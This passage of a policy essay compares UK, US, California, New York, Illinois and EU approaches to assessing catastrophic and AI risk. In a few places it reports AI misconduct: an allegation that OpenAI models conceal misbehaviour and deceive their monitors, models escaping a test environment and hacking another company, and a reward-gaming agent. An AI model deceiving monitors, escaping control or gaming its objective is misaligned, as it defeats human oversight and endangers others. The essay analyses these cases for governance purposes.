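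An influenza briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows both problems. It acknowledges that a pandemic could be significantly worse than its worst-case scenario. It also leaves countermeasures out of its estimate of 750,000 deaths because their effect is hard to predict. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating how bad a pandemic could get, but a scenario in which half the country falls ill whatever the government does encourages officials to plan for mortuaries before mass testing.

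The government's defense, repeated in the 2025 register, is that a plan for influenza overlaps considerably with a plan for any disease that spreads through the air. The plans do overlap on hospital beds and staff shortages, though less on contact tracing and quarantine, which do little against a fast-moving flu but can slow other viruses.

### What the government changed

The 2023 edition extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. It also removed chronic risks from the register. According to the Cabinet Office, it added a measure of how much an emergency would disrupt the government's own services. Since 2025 officials have been able to update individual risks when new evidence appears, without waiting for a full reassessment.

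Officials no longer assume that the disease in the pandemic scenario is influenza. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that they now consider all five main ways a disease can spread, including touch and insect bites. An independent chair leads each panel of experts, and the government has held its largest pandemic exercise to date. It has also asked for views on how the Civil Contingencies Act should change.

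The Inquiry had urged the government to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, and the government has partly done so. In the 2025 edition, it promised multiple and varied scenarios. The 2026 matrix has three entries for flooding and four for disease in farm animals, but still only one for a pandemic. Planners therefore cannot use the public register to compare a mild but very infectious virus with a rare and deadly one.

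### The American assessment of global catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 became law that December as part of the annual defense bill. It covers much larger disasters than the British register. Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. It also asked about human extinction.

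The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to assess these risks within a year and every ten years after that. Congress asked for experts' estimates of their likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for particular threats only where these were feasible and credible. The Act mentioned severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

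RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. The emerging technology it studied was AI. Its firmest numbers were for supervolcanoes and for asteroids and comets, since geologists and astronomers can estimate how often eruptions and impacts occur. AI has no comparable historical record, and RAND did not give a probability for an AI catastrophe. It described AI mainly as something that could make other disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe, and that could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure. It also considered whether humans might lose control over their own future.

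*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, describes AI as adding to existing dangers such as cyberattacks and the spread of biological weapons.

RAND found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. Such a conclusion can be sound even when nobody knows the level of the risk. If more laboratories can engineer a virus and safeguards have not improved, an analyst can say that the danger is growing, whether it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

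The assessment had limited legal consequences. FEMA had to add a strategy to its emergency plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the strategy in an exercise. The Act did not require any agency to make a catastrophe less likely. The next assessment is not due until about the end of 2033. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to review each risk as often as it changes would suit the American law too.

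On March 18, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that was closer to the British model. It gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would identify and quantify natural and malign risks to the country's infrastructure. The order covers a narrower subject than the 2022 Act, and it requires quantification without the Act's exception for estimates that would not be credible.

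### Risks with no known likelihood

A risk matrix sorts risks into columns by probability, with no column for "unknown". Officials have dealt in three ways with risks whose likelihood they cannot estimate.

A national risk register may leave out a risk that nobody can quantify. The internal British guidance listed both a lack of evidence and a probability below 1 in 100,000 as reasons for keeping a risk off the assessment. Officials placed both kinds of risk under review. But a risk that experts have studied and found remote is very different from one that nobody has been able to study. Like the American rule of 1986 on impact statements, this filter is most likely to exclude new hazards.

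Officials may also put the risk in a position that the evidence does not support. Sunstein could not choose between 10%, 20% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years. If the annual chance is constant, these figures imply about 1%, 2% and 9% over five years. The first two would score 3 and the last would score 4, a small difference on this scale. But a single dot would hide larger disagreements. An expert who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year would give the risk a score of 1, and one who thought it slightly lower would leave it out altogether.

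Averaging can mislead in a similar way. The British government groups some sensitive risks and plots their average scores. Suppose one attack is likely but minor, scoring 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another is unlikely but catastrophic, scoring 1 and 5. Their average is 3 on both scales, which describes neither attack. The government has good reason to avoid giving attackers useful details, but the average is not a reliable estimate for any real event.

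The third way is to list the risk apart from the others, as the government does with AI. It has done the same with some acts of war. The 2025 edition described a conventional attack on the British mainland and an attack on a NATO ally but placed neither on the matrix, although it scored an attack on a partner outside NATO. Listing a risk separately is more honest than making up a score, and it lets officials describe the danger at length. But people use the matrix to decide what to prepare for first, and may overlook anything not on it.

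The British register already has most of what it needs for a better solution. Its entries use lines to show uncertainty, and if experts disagreed widely enough, a line could run across all five likelihood columns. The department responsible would still have to write a scenario for losing control of an AI system and estimate the harm, so local planners could see how bad the government thought it might be.

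## California's legal definition of catastrophic AI risk, and the New York and Illinois laws

The British government's public risk register has no scenario for losing control of an AI system. In 2025, California legislators defined that danger in law, without estimating its odds, and required the companies that train the most capable models to look for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed their bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025, and developers have had to comply since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same definition, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

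### The definition

California's SB 53, reprinted in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm that meets three conditions.

- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
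- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The statute requires both a harm of a certain size and one of the specified kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. A model that escapes its developer's control but harms no one has therefore not caused a catastrophe under the statute, though the incident may make a later catastrophe easier to foresee.

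Developers can leave out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. They can also leave out risks from lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes military uses, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable" and "material", terms the statute does not define. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of causing one that kills 10,000. The expected toll is four deaths a year from the first model and one death a century from the second. The first risk could never qualify as catastrophic under the law, however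 likely the accident, but the second would qualify if a court considered odds of 1 in 1 million foreseeable and material.

It is hard to predict how a court would rule on whether a catastrophic AI risk was foreseeable. Japanese judges disagreed about whether the Fukushima tsunami was foreseeable, even though a government committee had published a probability. AI developers have much less history to work from than seismologists.

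New York's original bill set a higher bar by requiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, hardly any catastrophe would have qualified. Yost raised the same objection to a probability threshold for worst-case analysis. New York dropped the phrase when it adopted California's definition.

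The severity threshold is fairly low for a law about catastrophes. An accident that killed 51 people would score 3 out of 5 for deaths on the British register. A developer has the same duties whether it finds a risk of that size or a risk to millions of lives.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a group with little scientific training uses a frontier model to work out how to grow and release a dangerous virus, and 200 people die. If the model gave expert-level help, this case meets every condition. The developer's best defense would be that the group could have found much the same instructions in published papers.

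Now suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a payments company without anyone directing it. The stolen money and the repairs come to $300 million, and the company's shares lose $5 billion in value. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, but the fall in share value does not count, so the damage is $700 million short of the threshold.

Harm that builds up slowly is harder to classify. Suppose that over 18 months, unsupervised AI agents trick 50,000 people out of $40,000 each, or $2 billion in total. Theft by false pretense is also on the law's list, and the total is twice the law's damage threshold, but each theft is far below it. Because the statute doesn't define "incident", California's attorney general could argue that the whole campaign was one incident, and the developer would respond that each theft was a separate one.

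| | Engineered virus | Payments company | Slow fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 200 deaths | $300 million, plus $5 billion in share value | $2 billion |
| Large enough? | Yes | No | Only in total |
| Single incident? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Conduct on the list? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk? | Yes, if foreseeable and material | No | Probably not |

The single-incident condition makes the law easier to apply, because a developer can consider how bad one event might be. But it excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as bad medical advice that kills people one at a time. Bad medical advice also isn't on the law's list of conduct. The British government, by contrast, has a separate document for chronic risks.

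A developer has to apply the definition before any of this happens, so its own staff are the first to judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material.

### What developers must do

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

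When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. For smaller frontier developers, the report is mainly a product description that gives the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

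A company may use its most capable model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. Every three months, large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A similar duty would have made it much harder for TEPCO to keep its tsunami calculation from the Japanese regulator.

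The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law, they may report it to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. The danger can come from any general-purpose model the company makes, even one too small to be a frontier model. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the complaint. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

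Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish or file a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

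### Computing power and revenue as proxies

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so legislators used the amount of computation needed to train it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

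This proxy is practical because a developer can estimate the total number of training operations before training starts, and both the developer and the state can apply the rule without agreeing on how to test for danger. The European Union also counts training operations but sets a different threshold.

But a rule based on a proxy can fail to serve its purpose. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this "governance misspecification" and compares it with a boat-racing game whose designers told an AI agent to collect as many points as possible. The agent kept collecting the same power-ups, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could likewise build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it is in use, even if running longer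 lets it solve harder problems.

Revenue is a proxy for the ability to afford compliance. It works well for established companies, but a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would avoid most of the duties. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may need to legislate again. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can check. Counting computing operations fits those aims better than testing capabilities does, even if capabilities are a better guide to danger.

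### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of California's law word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's must describe how it "approaches" each one. This small difference might matter because a vague paragraph would be harder to defend in New York.

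New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers pay for the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and they must renew it at least every two years. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than a safety license. The office can write rules and demand further reports, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks for safety frameworks. But the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

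Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must publish a framework from January 1, 2028, and each year pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the framework requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report material deviations and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent audit requirement in the California or New York laws.

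| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

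Dunne (2026), of George Washington University, thinks the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated, since California requires transparency, New York creates an oversight office and Illinois requires audits. A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework for all of them, so an Illinois auditor may check much the same document that California requires.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omitted them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors and require them to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires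 a developer to have an audit, although under one of them an audit can help reduce the developer's liability for harm.

### The evidence dilemma

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, and a working group of experts then advised the state on what to do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state would let them design their own safeguards, require them to disclose the evidence, and give outsiders ways to check it.

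*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defends disclosure laws as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

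This is a good argument for a first law. Justice Stevens suggested something similar in the benzene case when he endorsed monitoring below the exposure limit. Disclosure also costs little, so it would be worth its cost even if it made a catastrophe only slightly less likely. Nobody can show that it has even that effect, but a more expensive measure such as a ban would have to reduce the risk far more to be justified.

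The argument depends on somebody using the evidence. Regulators of asbestos or benzene could watch workers for decades, but Singer and colleagues note that AI risks went from hypothetical to documented in a single year. Models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step, and want better evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. One of the study's writers has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

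### No duty to reduce a risk

A developer in California could find a catastrophic risk, summarize it in a transparency report and release the model the same day without breaking the law, unless its own framework prohibited this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

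The American law on environmental impact statements has the same gap. SB 53 is somewhat stronger because a developer has to keep the promises in its framework, but this also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A developer risks a penalty if it pledges never to release a model above some threshold and then releases one, but it risks almost nothing by pledging to "consider appropriate safeguards." It can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

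An earlier text of New York's RAISE bill, on the State Senate website, would have required developers to implement safeguards to prevent an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendment left this duty out. It would not have needed a probability either, because courts decide what is reasonable in negligence cases without one. But developers would have had to guess what a judge would later call unreasonable.

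A federal bill would rely more on outside judgment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". "Acceptable" is another qualitative term, but at least someone other than the developer would interpret it.

Officials have sometimes stopped a release without using any of these laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The state laws give officials no comparable power to block a model for being too dangerous.

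### Safety claims that tests cannot verify

Another paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

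Audits would help with this, but an auditor who confirms that a company ran the tests in its framework has not confirmed that the model is safe. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a model to help with a weapon, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The tests can therefore rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 with about 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million attempts would succeed about 1,000 times. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1 million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

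Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI trained models that conceal misbehavior and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. The more often models do this, the less a clean test result shows about their behavior in real use. A developer may therefore report accurate test results and claim in good faith that a model is safe when it is not.

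Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of California's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Illinois's ban on payment by results addresses the crudest form of the problem, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

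### The first year of SB 53

The public can read developers' frameworks and transparency reports on the developers' websites, but can learn very little about what developers file with the state. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and the Act does not require even an anonymized public version. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of aggregated information, but only on critical safety incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

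Early in 2026 the Office still had not released its official reporting system, and its website listed contact details for developers to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. In November, Singer and colleagues were still discussing how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The public filings don't show how many catastrophic risks developers have found in internal use, or whether reporting them to the state has changed any company's decision.

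The largest enforcement action so far suggests that transparency has been limited. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous.

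Bonta is also the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. Yet almost eleven months after the law took effect, his complaint alleged that the true risk of future harm was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

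Newsom had already ordered a review of the law. His executive order of September 18, described in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), asked experts whether outside organizations should verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments. The experts' recommendations, published on November 18, go much further than disclosure. Under these, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

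In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and explains that one such limit would cap the computing power a company can use to have AI do AI research. None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through after he takes office in January.

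## The European Union's category of systemic risk and its thresholds

The European Union already has powers similar to some that California's experts recommended. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act of 2024 has allowed the EU's executive, the European Commission, to test the most capable AI models, order their developers to correct problems, and recall models from the market. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*. A model falls into that category mainly because of what it can do, and nobody has to estimate first how likely it is to cause harm.

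### Two definitions of risk

The Act defines risk conventionally, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It defines systemic risk separately, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the models.

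The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines capabilities as "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the leading models improve, and a model that ranked among the best in 2024 may fall below it two years later without having become any safer.

California's law defines the harm by thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The EU definition has no minimum harm and no single-incident condition, so it can cover damage that builds up slowly, such as the hypothetical fraud that probably escapes California's law. It is also much vaguer, because a judge would find it harder to decide when an effect on society as a whole has become significant than to count deaths.

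### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Comparing every new model with the best ones would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the 10,000 chips that would need about four months to reach California's would reach the EU's in 12 days. In July 2025 the EU's threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

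A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. It may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the developer has substantiated the argument (EY, 2025). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a developer might show that an inefficient training run used 2 × 10^25 operations but produced a model far weaker than the leading ones. Arguing only that good safeguards make harm unlikely would probably fail.

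The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, as OSHA's policy on carcinogens put it on industry. But the developer only has to show that its model is not among the most capable, which is easier than showing that the model is safe. A developer that can't show this has to manage the risk but can still sell the model.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of computation. Designation can therefore cover a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. California's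 threshold cannot cover such a model. But someone has to notice the model before it can be designated, and its developer has little reason to draw attention to it.

The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The dangers they must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and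 colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

The IAPP guide notes that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a powerful model that is never released may fall outside it. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

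### The Code of Practice from identification to report

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts provided that detail in July 2025 in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. According to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

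Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company first lists the systemic risks its model could pose, drawing on past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It must also include the risks the Code specifies for every model, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The drafters invoked the precautionary principle for risks with too little data, and asked companies to extrapolate from current trends in AI development.

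For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". Like the British risk register and the old American worst-case rule, the Code does not specify how many things the company should assume will go wrong at once.

The company then analyzes each risk by reviewing research, consulting experts, testing the model and working out how its capabilities could lead to harm. The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. After release, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards.

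Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A company can use words even if it could have calculated a number. Qualitative estimates let it assess risks for which any number would be invented, but "unlikely" might mean 1 in 10 to one manager and 1 in 10,000 to another. The AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these developers) cannot tell which the company meant unless the company defines the word.

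The company compares its findings with the *risk tiers* already defined in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For biology, a company might put a model that helps trained scientists fix failed experiments in one tier, and a model that can guide a beginner through the whole process in the next. The company must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, of a size the Code does not set, in case the tests underestimated the model or people get around the safeguards.

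CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It sees an advantage in making them decide early, because then they cannot relax the standard just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks, but they must explain each change and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

In its framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Commission has discussed such forecasts with the Code's signatories, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. These forecasts are easier to check than estimates of harm. If a company gives a 10% chance of reaching a tier within a year and reaches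 it in three months, the Office has some evidence about how well the company forecasts.

A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw one already on sale, and then assess the risks again. California has no equivalent rule.

Finally, the company must send a report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office does not have to rely on the company's summary. Companies must normally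 update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They need to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A rule requiring companies to state when their safety justifications would fail could have helped at Fukushima. TEPCO would have had to tell its regulator that its safety case depended on no tsunami rising above 10 meters, and to revise that case once its contractor calculated a wave of 15.7 meters.

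The Code also separates the people who create a risk from those who check it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Research and product managers can own the risks from their work, but to be sure of meeting the requirement, a large company should assign monitoring to an executive who runs neither research nor product development. At TEPCO, by contrast, the deputy head of the nuclear division decided what to do about the tsunami calculation.

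### Thresholds in computing power, capability and probability

The EU uses computing power to decide which models need scrutiny, and capability tiers to help decide whether a company may release them. Engineers in older industries often use a third kind of threshold, based on the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three.

| | Computing power | Capability | Probability of harm |
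|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do | How likely a harm of a given size is |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the developer's training records | Testers with access to the model | Experts can review the calculation, but often cannot check the result |
| How it fails | A model needs less computation than expected | Tests miss an ability, or the ability does not lead to harm | Defensible estimates differ too widely |

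Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only as a first filter. Suppose a developer finds a training method that needs a fifth of the usual computation, and uses it to match the capabilities of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The new model would take only 8 × 10^24 operations to train, which puts it below the EU threshold.

Capability is closer to the danger, but a test result depends on the testers' skill. If a model fails to break into a network during testing, the testers may record that it lacks the ability. After release, a user who gives the same model better tools and more time might get it to break in. Tests can also overstate capability, since a model may pass a written biology test without being much help in a laboratory.

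Probability thresholds address the danger most directly. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. But as in the trillion-dollar example, regulators can't tell whether a risk is within the limit if experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

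Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using probability thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the latter for decisions. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack with an engineered virus. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try, and safeguards to stop 99 out of 100. If *s* is the chance that a group succeeds once it gets the model's full help, the limit is:

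10 × 1/100 × *s* = 1/10,000, so *s* = 1 in 1,000.

The company would then look for the capabilities that would give a group a 1 in 1,000 chance, and set its threshold there. But if 100 groups might try and the safeguards stop only 90 out of 100, the limit on *s* falls to 1 in 100,000. The capability threshold is no more certain than the estimates behind it. The calculation is still worth doing because it gives critics more to challenge than a company's bare statement that its threshold is low enough. They can dispute the number of groups or the strength of the safeguards separately.

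Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about the first step. They warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may vary too widely to give a clear line, and they advise generous safety margins. Koessler and colleagues share much of this concern. They do not want a probability threshold to decide a release by itself, partly because companies would then have a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They would give such thresholds more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

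In 2024, they found that companies had begun to define thresholds by capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, matched particular capabilities with safety measures. No company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They called this threshold very vague.

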